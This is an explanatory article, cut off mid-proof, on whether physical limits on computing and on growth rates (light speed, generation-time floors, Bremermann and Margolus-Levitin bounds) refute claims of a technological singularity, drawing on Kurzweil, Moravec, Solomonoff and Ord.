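# Physical limits on a technological singularity: light speed, channel capacity and the bounds on computing

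## What the singularity claim says, and which parts a physical limit could contradict

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technology change too fast for unaided humans to follow. Those who expect it, most prominently the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, argue that progress keeps speeding up because better computers help to design better computers. Some critics object on physical grounds. They point out that no signal travels faster than light, that every communication link carries a limited number of bits per second, and that a given amount of matter can compute only so fast and store only so much. A working computer must also get rid of heat. These critics conclude that growth must run into these limits and that the singularity therefore cannot happen.

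Whether that conclusion follows depends largely on what "singularity" means, and the people who popularized the word used it to mean different things.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary human progress in mind.

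The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that most later versions rely on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one than any human could, the better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

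The argument leaves out how big each improvement is and how long it takes. A series of machines can improve at every step and still never get far. For example, scores of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rise for ever but never reach 2. So the claim that each machine can build a better one doesn't imply an infinite rise, or even a large one. Good expected electronic pulses to give the machine a speed advantage of perhaps a million times over the brain, but thought it would still need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Those parts would have to exchange signals, and several of the physical objections concern that exchange.

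The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned Good's mechanism into a claim about prediction. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as the point at which "our old models must be discarded". Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers were the first to meet "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led, within a few decades, to beings whose actions they could not imagine. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A human-like mind running a million times faster would be only weakly superhuman. A dog's mind at that speed would presumably never arrive at a human insight, and strong superhumanity would likewise require a better kind of mind as well as a faster one. Neither kind requires any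 quantity to become infinite.

Kurzweil (2001) gives the quantitative version of the claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his account, people use the more capable methods from each stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. A technology also attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds a second layer of growth. Any particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new method then takes over and the exponential growth continues.

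Kurzweil's evidence for computing is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil infers that growth is double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Three doubling times are weak evidence for that pattern, but the plot shows that computing improved fast for decades before anyone made a microchip.

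Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gave the singularity a date, 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The research group AI Impacts has asked why the event should fall at that multiple, when the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would already be profound and disruptive. This suggests that the date marks a round number on a curve more than a distinct event. The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date but describes the rise as a millionfold enhancement of human intelligence through direct connection to AI.

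The term still has no settled meaning. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk claimed that the singularity had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, nobody making such claims had defined the word. He considered definitions including technology beyond human control, humans merged with AI through brain implants, and a future nobody can foresee. A limit on computing speed has no direct bearing on most of these. For example, people can lose control of a machine that runs far below any physical limit. Physics can contradict the singularity claim only if the claim is about the size or speed of something.

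### Units and growth curves

A bit is the smallest unit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. An operation is one elementary step of computing, such as adding two numbers. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives. Bandwidth, in everyday computing, is the number of bits a link carries each second, though radio engineers also use the word for the range of frequencies a signal occupies. Latency and bandwidth are independent. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, whether the link carries a thousand bits per second or a trillion.

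Let *x* be whatever is growing, such as the speed of computers as a multiple of their speed today, and let *t* be the time in years.

In exponential growth, the increase per year is proportional to *x* itself (d*x*/d*t* = *rx*). The doubling time stays constant.

In hyperbolic growth, the increase per year rises faster than *x*, for example as its square (d*x*/d*t* = *cx*²). Each doubling then takes less time than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers gives an example that he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose, as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out, that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level machines take over the designing. They need two years for the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, the next three. The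 total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and an infinite number of doublings fits inside it. The smooth curve *x* = 4/(4 − *t*) passes through exactly these points. At *t* = 4 the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, or a vertical asymptote, and the shared word accounts for a good deal of the confusion.

Logistic growth, or the S-curve, starts out exponential, then slows and levels off as *x* nears a ceiling *K* (d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)).

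The table shows all three curves from the same starting point. The exponential doubles every two years, the hyperbolic curve is the one in Chalmers's example, and the logistic curve has the same initial growth rate as the exponential but a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.4 |
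| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 10 | 32 | no value | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | no value | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | no value | 970 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | no value | 999 |

After ten years the exponential and logistic columns differ by only about 3 per cent. With ordinary errors in the data, anyone measuring a real technology at that stage would have trouble telling which curve it was on, and could not estimate the ceiling from the trend. That is a reason to look for the ceiling in physics instead. Double exponential growth, which Kurzweil infers, eventually exceeds any plain exponential but is finite on every date.

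### Three readings of the claim

Chalmers sorts the uses of "singularity" into a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate one (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). To see what a physical limit can do, it helps to divide the claim by how far the growth goes:

- **Reading (a):** intelligence or knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.
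- **Reading (b):** exponential growth never ends.
- **Reading (c):** growth carries machines far beyond humans before it levels off.

Writers switch between these claims, often within a few pages. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes growth that will "appear to explode into infinity", which sounds like (a), but in the same essay he denies that growth rates literally become infinite. His rule that a new method always replaces an exhausted one has no end point, so taken literally it implies (b). The prediction for 2045 is a finite multiple, which is an example of (c).

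If physics sets any finite ceiling *M* on *x*, then reading (a) is false, because it requires *x* to pass every finite number, including *M*, before the date of the singularity.

Under reading (b), let *x* start at *x*₀ and double every *T* years. It reaches the ceiling after

*T* × log₂(*M*/*x*₀) years,

and exponential growth must have stopped by then. The ratio *M*/*x*₀ is the headroom, the factor by which the technology could still improve. Take a headroom of 10³⁰, which is a million million million million million, and a doubling every year, which is roughly the pace Kurzweil gives for information technology. The formula gives about 100 years. With a headroom of 10⁶⁰ it gives about 200. Squaring the headroom only doubles the wait, so a generous ceiling does very little to rescue (b), and double exponential growth would get there sooner still.

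Kurzweil's favourite illustration makes the same point. The inventor of chess asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. By the last square the emperor owes 18 million trillion grains, and growing them would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included. The inventor doesn't get the rice in either version of the story. In one the emperor goes bankrupt, and in the other the inventor is beheaded.

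Both refutations assume that the limit applies to the quantity that is supposed to grow. A limit on operations per second caps intelligence only if further gains in intelligence continue to require more operations, which is a separate dispute.

Reading (c) is much harder to refute because it already includes a ceiling, so only the ceiling's height matters. Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but observes that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. A process that brought machines up to those limits could therefore make them far surpass humans. His formal argument for superintelligence requires only a system at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, and none of its premises involves an infinite quantity.

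Kurzweil's prediction can be converted into a computing rate and compared with physical limits. He puts the computing equivalent of one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2005, so the equivalent for all human brains was about 6.5 × 10²⁵. A billion times that is 6.5 × 10³⁴ calculations per second, the rate the prediction implies for 2045. A physical limit would contradict the prediction if it kept the combined rate of all computers that year below this figure. If the limit is far higher, the prediction may still fail for other reasons. The 2001 essay predicts that by the end of the century machine intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than human intelligence. By the same conversion, that is about 10⁴⁰ calculations per second if the comparison is with one brain, and nearly 10⁵⁰ if it is with all of them.

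A physical limit may also be irrelevant because something else stops progress first. Vinge imagined a future in which single neurons turn out to compute far more than most people assumed. Hardware might then be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain instead of three, and engineers might never automate the design work needed to close the gap. Computers would become very powerful, but their performance would level off before they became intelligent. Vinge thought people would look back on the period as a golden age and also as the end of progress. Reading (c) would fail in this case even though no law of physics set the limit.

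For (c) to describe a technological singularity, the steep part of the curve also has to be fast by human standards. A billionfold rise over ten thousand years would carry machines far beyond humans, but humans could follow every step. A physical limit can therefore weaken (c) by restricting either how far the curve rises or how fast.

Physical limits could both set a ceiling on growth and slow its pace. Quantum mechanics limits how many steps per second a system with a given amount of energy can take. Together with gravity, it also limits how many bits fit into a region of space. Thermodynamics sets the minimum heat a computer must release for each bit it erases. These three limits mostly affect the height of the ceiling. The speed of light affects the pace more, because it delays every exchange between distant parts of a machine, and larger machines have longer delays. Information theory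 sets a maximum rate at which a noisy link can carry data reliably. The speed of light and the expansion of the universe also restrict how much matter a civilisation can reach to keep growing, and how soon. Chip factories and power stations have nearer limits, which engineers may reach long before any of the others.

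## The growth equations, and what a minimum time per step does to them

Kurzweil set out the mathematics behind his claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Some of the appendix's equations reach infinity at a finite date, while others always stay finite. An equation of one kind can differ from an equation of the other by only a logarithm.

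### Kurzweil's model

Let *V* be computing power, which Kurzweil measures in calculations per second per unit of cost, and let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so *W* grows exponentially. Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative. Better circuits, processor layouts and algorithms each multiply a computer's speed, so he would expect their combined effect to be a product, but the model only adds them.

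To account for the shrinking doubling times in his historical data, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and takes these to grow exponentially as well: *N* = *c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*) *W*

The factor in front of *W* is the growth rate, and it rises exponentially, so this is double exponential growth, which stays finite.

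That result depends on resources growing independently of knowledge. If spending on computing rose in proportion to knowledge, *N* would be proportional to *W*, and the right-hand side would contain *W*². Kurzweil's appendix also covers this kind of equation. For d*W*/d*t* = *W*ᵃ with any *a* above 1, the solution becomes infinite at a finite time. Starting from *W* = 1, that time is *t* = 1/(*a* − 1), which is 1 for *a* = 2 and 10 for *a* = 1.1.

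Kurzweil rejects these solutions because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy", and because he thinks the data so far match a double exponential. The first reason is an argument from physical limits, which his critics also use against reading (a). He takes the same position in the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, where he predicts that technology will improve so steeply before mid-century that the curve will look vertical, but adds that "the growth rates will still be finite".

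The equation he prefers is

d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. He bases the second term on the value of networks. If the Internet doubles in size, Kurzweil argues, it becomes more useful to him, but not twice as useful. He estimates that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, *n*, so that its total value grows as *n* log *n*. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed *n*², which Kurzweil considers an overstatement.

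Starting from *W* = 1, the exact solution is exp(eᵗ − 1). The appendix gives exp(eᵗ), which is too large by a constant factor of about 2.7 but has the same shape. Knowledge reaches 5.6 at *t* = 1, about 600 at *t* = 2 and about 190 million at *t* = 3, but it never becomes infinite.

The choice between *n* log *n* and *n*² matters much more. With Metcalfe's rule, *n*², the second term would be *W*², and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's finite answer therefore depends on an estimate of how much people gain from a larger network, and the appendix contains no separate evidence that knowledge about computers grows by the same rule.

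### The border between finite and infinite growth

The roboticist Hans Moravec had been working on similar equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from the assumption that innovations multiply one another's effects, so that *V* = exp(*W*). If a constant number of humans do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* is negative and counts down to an infinite value at *t* = 0. Moravec considered a mixture of the two the most realistic case. Humans keep working at their steady pace while computers contribute more and more:

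d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, which gives *V* = 1/(e⁻ᵗ − 1).

This curve also becomes infinite at *t* = 0, but it stays close to the exponential it started from until shortly before then. Suppose computing power doubled every two years in the era of human research. Ten years before *t* = 0, the curve is only 3 per cent above that exponential. It is 33 per cent above four years before, and twice as high two years before.

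Moravec thought *V* = exp(*W*) was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computing. He replaced exp(*W*) with much slower-growing functions and, to his surprise, the infinity remained. This was true even for *V* = *W*², where the number of computers and the power of each both grow in proportion to knowledge. He got an ordinary exponential only when he weakened the assumption to *V* = *W*.

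*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec in which Kurzweil defended the *W* log *W* form as more plausible than any power of *W* above 1, for the reason he later gave in the book. That October, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the exact border between the two kinds of growth. The table shows some cases on either side. Its unit of time is the time the plain exponential takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

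| d*W*/d*t* | *W* at time *t*, starting from 1 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | eᵗ | never |
| *W*(1 + ln *W*) | exp(eᵗ − 1) | never |
| *W*(1 + ln *W*)² | exp(*t*/(1 − *t*)) | at *t* = 1 |
| *W*¹·¹ | (10/(10 − *t*))¹⁰ | at *t* = 10 |
| *W*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | at *t* = 1 |

The second row is Kurzweil's equation, and squaring its logarithmic factor brings the infinity back. Moravec found that he could multiply Kurzweil's original growth rate by the logarithm of the logarithm, then by the logarithm of that, and so on indefinitely, and the result stayed finite. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produced an infinity again.

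The second and fourth rows show that a measured trend can be a poor guide to whether growth will reach infinity. The second equation never does, but it grows faster than the fourth, which does, at every *W* from 1 up to about 5 × 10¹⁵. At *t* = 3 the second has reached 190 million and the fourth has reached 35. Someone who measured both over the first fifteen orders of magnitude would probably pick the wrong one as the equation that reaches infinity.

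### What the historical record can show

In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) fitted growth curves to six long-run trends in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected plain exponential growth for all six. A hyperbola fitted the data better than a double exponential more often than not, which counts against Kurzweil's claim that the trends match a double exponential.

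Nagy and his co-authors take a hyperbolic trend as a sign that some other process must take over before the infinite date, not that technology will become infinite. They therefore criticise Kurzweil for dismissing hyperbolic growth because infinity is absurd. Their example is a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, which fitted a hyperbola to the growth of the human population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the historical data very well, but fertility then fell, and the population departed from the curve long before that date.

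The same history is evidence against part of an objection by the computer scientist Ed Felten. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the human population's growth rate had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. Growth faster than exponential has therefore occurred over long periods. Christiano agreed with Felten that it cannot continue indefinitely, but asked whether there was still room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year.

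A more basic objection is that research gets harder. Soon after Moravec posted his 1999 equations, Hal Finney wrote on a mailing list that he doubted knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He thought returns would diminish, and that a growing number of computers and people would spend more of their effort on coordination (quoted in Hanson 1999, *Re: Hans Moravec*).

Economists have an equation for this, which Ord takes from the growth theorist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour:

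d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas becoming harder to find, while δ is a constant for productivity per researcher. With a fixed number of human researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. In recent models of AI research, *L* stands for AI systems instead of human researchers. If *A* measures how efficiently these systems use a fixed stock of computers, then *L* is proportional to *A* and the exponent of *A* becomes 1 + λ − β. When λ is larger than β, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2. The equation includes both of Finney's effects, but they prevent the infinity only if β is at least as large as λ.

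### Solomonoff's model and the generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, with each bit of progress immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a better machine can't contribute until someone has designed it, built it and switched it on. The time from one system to its improved successor is the generation time. Vinge assumed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that each generation of machines would produce its successors "on a still-shorter time scale".

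An early explicit model of shrinking rounds came from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He attributed the halving to the work of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he reasoned, it would take two years instead of four. Let *c* be the size of the combined community, with the human community counting as 1, let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, and let *R* be the rate of spending on AI:

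d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, with *A* = (ln 2)/4

Spending adds artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then buys more of them. For any positive *R*, the size of the community becomes infinite at a finite date. When *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, and the date is about four and a half years away. It is about 11 years away with a tenth of that spending, and about 21 with a hundredth.

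Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He noted that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. He still considered it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. This is a version of reading (c), with a ceiling far lower than Kurzweil's.

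If every step consists entirely of thinking, Solomonoff's model reduces to the series in Chalmers's example, which becomes infinite after 48 months.

### Ord's theorem

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in August 2026 what exactly produces the infinity in models like these. He starts from the general equation d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), where *A* is some measure of an AI system's capability and *f* is any function that stays positive. At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times gives the total time to rise from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity:

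*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, the capability becomes infinite at the date *t**. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For *f*(*A*) = *A*² and a starting level of 1, the time to reach level *A* is 1 − 1/*A*, which never exceeds 1. For *f*(*A*) = *A* ln *A*, starting from 2.718, the time is ln(ln *A*). Reaching 10¹⁰⁰ takes 5.4 units of time, and reaching a number with a million digits takes only about 14.6. But the time has no upper limit, so the capability is finite on every date. Moravec's chain of logarithms marks the same border between growth that becomes infinite at a finite date and growth that doesn't.

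In a continuous model, then, growth that is faster than exponential and yet never infinite occupies only a narrow strip. Ord argues that the strip becomes the normal case once the model includes separate steps. Let *A*ₙ be the capability after *n* rounds of improvement, with

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ).

If *f*(*A*) = *A*², *A* reaches infinity in a finite time when time is continuous. In discrete steps, each step adds *A*² to *A*, so a starting value of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but every value is finite for any choice of *f*, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

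An infinite value at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of round *n*. Ord's theorem is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.
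- The gains in capability add up to infinity. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

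Neither condition can compensate for the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1/*n* and each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Growth is extremely fast, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite total, so capability remains finite at every date. In the second, the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/*n*¹·⁰¹, and round *n* adds only 1/*n* to capability. The total gain after a million rounds is only about 14, but it grows without limit as the rounds continue. Because the generation times add up to roughly 100 units, capability becomes infinite at that date.

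For the same reason, a shrinking doubling time proves little about whether growth is hyperbolic. If each round takes a year and multiplies capability by ten, then by a hundred, then by ten thousand, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year. Ord gives a similar warning about measured growth rates. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continued, its value would still be finite on every date, though many people would take the growth for hyperbolic.

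Real progress may not come in separate rounds, since thousands of projects overlap and their results arrive all the time. Ord also considers a continuous version with a delay, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*(*t* − *T*)), in which today's rate of progress depends on the capability available a time *T* ago. With a fixed delay, capability cannot reach infinity in this version either. During any period of length *T*, the rate of progress depends only on levels that capability had reached before the period began. Those levels were finite, so the gain during the period is finite too, and the same holds for the next period.

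### Infinities that break no physical law

The theorem applies to whatever *A* measures, but the choice of measure affects the three readings differently. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. Elo is based on the logarithm of a player's strength, a number that gives the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by strength. Reading (b), endless exponential growth, can therefore be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. Reading (a) is more robust, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

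Some measures, however, can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between failures. A system that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in 1,000 completes about 1,000. If the system stops failing, the measure becomes infinite, but the system's accuracy has only risen to 100 per cent.

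Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, behaves in a similar way. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing, and in recent years it has grown exponentially or faster. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's set, however long, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Physics doesn't rule out an infinite horizon, but that isn't the infinite intelligence or knowledge that reading (a) claims.

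### A floor under the generation time

If no round can ever take less than some minimum time, the generation times cannot add up to a finite total, and reading (a) fails. Unlike the argument in the previous section, this one does not require a limit on the quantity that grows, so it would hold even if matter could compute without limit.

If no doubling can take less than one month, the first five doublings in the series that starts with 24 months still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, and ends at month 47.5. By month 48, when computing speed would become infinite in the original series, it has risen 64-fold. After that it doubles every month, which is 4,096-fold growth a year.

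| Shortest possible doubling | Growth by month 48 | Time to a billionfold rise | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | just under 4 years | no value |
| One day | 2,048-fold | 4.1 years | about 10¹¹⁰-fold |
| One month | 64-fold | 6 years | 4,096-fold |
| Six months | 16-fold | 17 years | 4-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 31 years | 2-fold |

Even a very short minimum time per step would refute (a). If each step took at least one nanosecond, in which light travels about 30 centimetres, only 57 doublings would fit into the 48 months. Growth would then be finite, at about 10¹⁷-fold.

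The floor can also apply to just part of a step. Suppose that 23 of the first 24 months are design work, which speeds up as the machines get faster, and that the other month is taken up by a process that doesn't speed up at all. Successive doublings then take 24, 12.5, 6.75 and 3.9 months, and later ones approach one month each. Only four finish by month 48, so the rise by then is 16-fold, although the fixed part was only 4 per cent of the first step.

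The floor doesn't rule out reading (b), because once it takes effect the growth is an ordinary exponential that could in principle continue for ever, so refuting (b) still requires a ceiling. It doesn't rule out reading (c) either, though how dramatic (c) is depends on how low the floor is. With a floor of a month, a billionfold rise comes two years later than it would have without one. With a floor of a year, the rise takes a generation, and people would have much more time to follow what was happening.

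Ord combines the floor on generation time and the ceiling on capability into a sequence of phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at a human pace. Then AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls, and growth becomes faster than exponential. As the generation time approaches its minimum, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed if each round still improves capability by a fixed proportion. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear instead. Finally, growth slows as capability nears a ceiling, so the whole curve is an S-curve. Ord's candidates for this ceiling range from a lack of training data to the limits of intelligence itself. In the one-month example, with a headroom of 10³⁰, the machine-speed phase would last about eight years.

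### What could set the floor

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero, but he bases this on the nature of the work, not on physics. AI research contains feedback loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan its work, can take seconds.

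The fast loops may not set the pace. Ord expects that a system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold will make some gains and then stop improving, because the model inside the scaffold hasn't changed. Further progress would then depend on a slower loop. If he is right, the effective minimum time per step is closer to months than to seconds. Even a loop of seconds is long enough to refute (a), so this uncertainty affects only the speed of (c).

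Researchers disagree about how far the slow loops could shorten. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) identified two bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires experiments that use a lot of computing. They concluded that workarounds might still allow a runaway feedback loop, even without additional chips. Ord discusses the possibility that AI systems make training itself faster, so that each generation would arrive sooner than the last. He notes that Eth and Davidson do not claim this could continue indefinitely, and he expects training time to reach a minimum.

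The nearest thing to a counter-argument predates Ord's paper. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), Tom Davidson concluded that training time would not stop progress from accelerating, because training runs would get shorter as the software improved. On Davidson's median assumptions, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, or six times when training runs are taken into account. In a very aggressive scenario the number rises from one to two, so the delay matters most where the predicted explosion is fastest.

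Davidson's second set of calculations gave a larger effect. When he assumed that the first training run takes 30 days, the explosion took about twice as long as it would without retraining, and more than seven months unless he chose very extreme values. He called the work a rough research note and expressed limited confidence in its methods. His results are consistent with Ord's theorem, because Davidson argues that progress can accelerate for a while and Ord denies only that it can accelerate to infinity. They differ on how long the acceleration lasts before training time stops falling, and no laboratory has yet automated its research enough to measure that.

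Ord also thinks that self-improving AI probably won't set off an explosion at all, according to the summary of an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026. His theorem doesn't establish this, and his paper warns against taking the theorem as reassurance. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

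Forecasts of a finite explosion can still involve very large gains. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 analysis by Davidson and Tom Houlden, assumes that after AI takes over AI research, software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches effective limits. That is 20 to 53 doublings. If each took a month, the growth would last between 20 months and about four and a half years.

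## How fast matter can compute and how much it can store

Only a limit on the quantity that grows can refute reading (b), endless exponential growth. The best-known limit for computing comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), in which the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd worked out what a one-kilogram computer could do if the laws of physics were its only constraint. His estimate combines a limit on speed with a limit on memory, both of which predate the paper.

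### Bremermann's limit

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply. Processing a bit means sending it over a channel inside the system, such as from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

Bremermann supposed that a machine represents information by energy levels. If it can tell levels apart only when they differ by at least Δ*E*, then an energy *E* provides at most *E*/Δ*E* markers, each worth one bit. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives the most energy a machine of mass *m* can use. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within Δ*E* requires a time of at least *h*/Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). Dividing the maximum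 number of bits by this minimum time gives a limit of *mc*²/*h* bits per second, or *c*²/*h* = 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram, which Bremermann rounded up.

Bremermann wanted to show that brute-force computation has limits. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10⁹³ bits, while chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. He inferred that faster computers alone would not overcome the difficulties researchers then had with pattern recognition and theorem proving. Computers have since become very good at chess and at recognising images without trying every possibility.

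The weak point in Bremermann's argument is its use of the uncertainty principle. He took the principle to mean that a precise energy measurement must take a long time. Lloyd calls this a fallacy that the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted in the 1960s. Critics also objected that Bremermann's count leaves out cases in which several states have the same energy.

### The Margolus-Levitin bound

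The bound physicists now use is based on how fast a system can change, instead of on measurement. When a computer flips a bit from 0 to 1, the new state has to be distinguishable from the old one. Two quantum states are perfectly distinguishable if they are orthogonal, meaning their overlap is zero. The speed of computing therefore depends on how soon a system can reach an orthogonal state.

An older result showed that this time is at least *h*/4Δ*E*, where Δ*E* is the spread of the system's energy around its average. That bound doesn't limit the speed of a machine with a given average energy, because the spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays the same. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that the time is also at least *h*/4*E*, where *E* is the average energy above the system's lowest possible level.

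The proof is short. A quantum state is a weighted combination of energy levels. Let *p*ₙ be the weight of the level with energy *E*ₙ, so that the weights add up to 1 and *E* = Σ *p*ₙ*E*ₙ. After a time *t*, the overlap with the original state is

*S*(*t*) = Σ *p*ₙ exp(−i*E*ₙ*t*/ħ), where ħ = *h*/2π.

For any *x* of zero or more,

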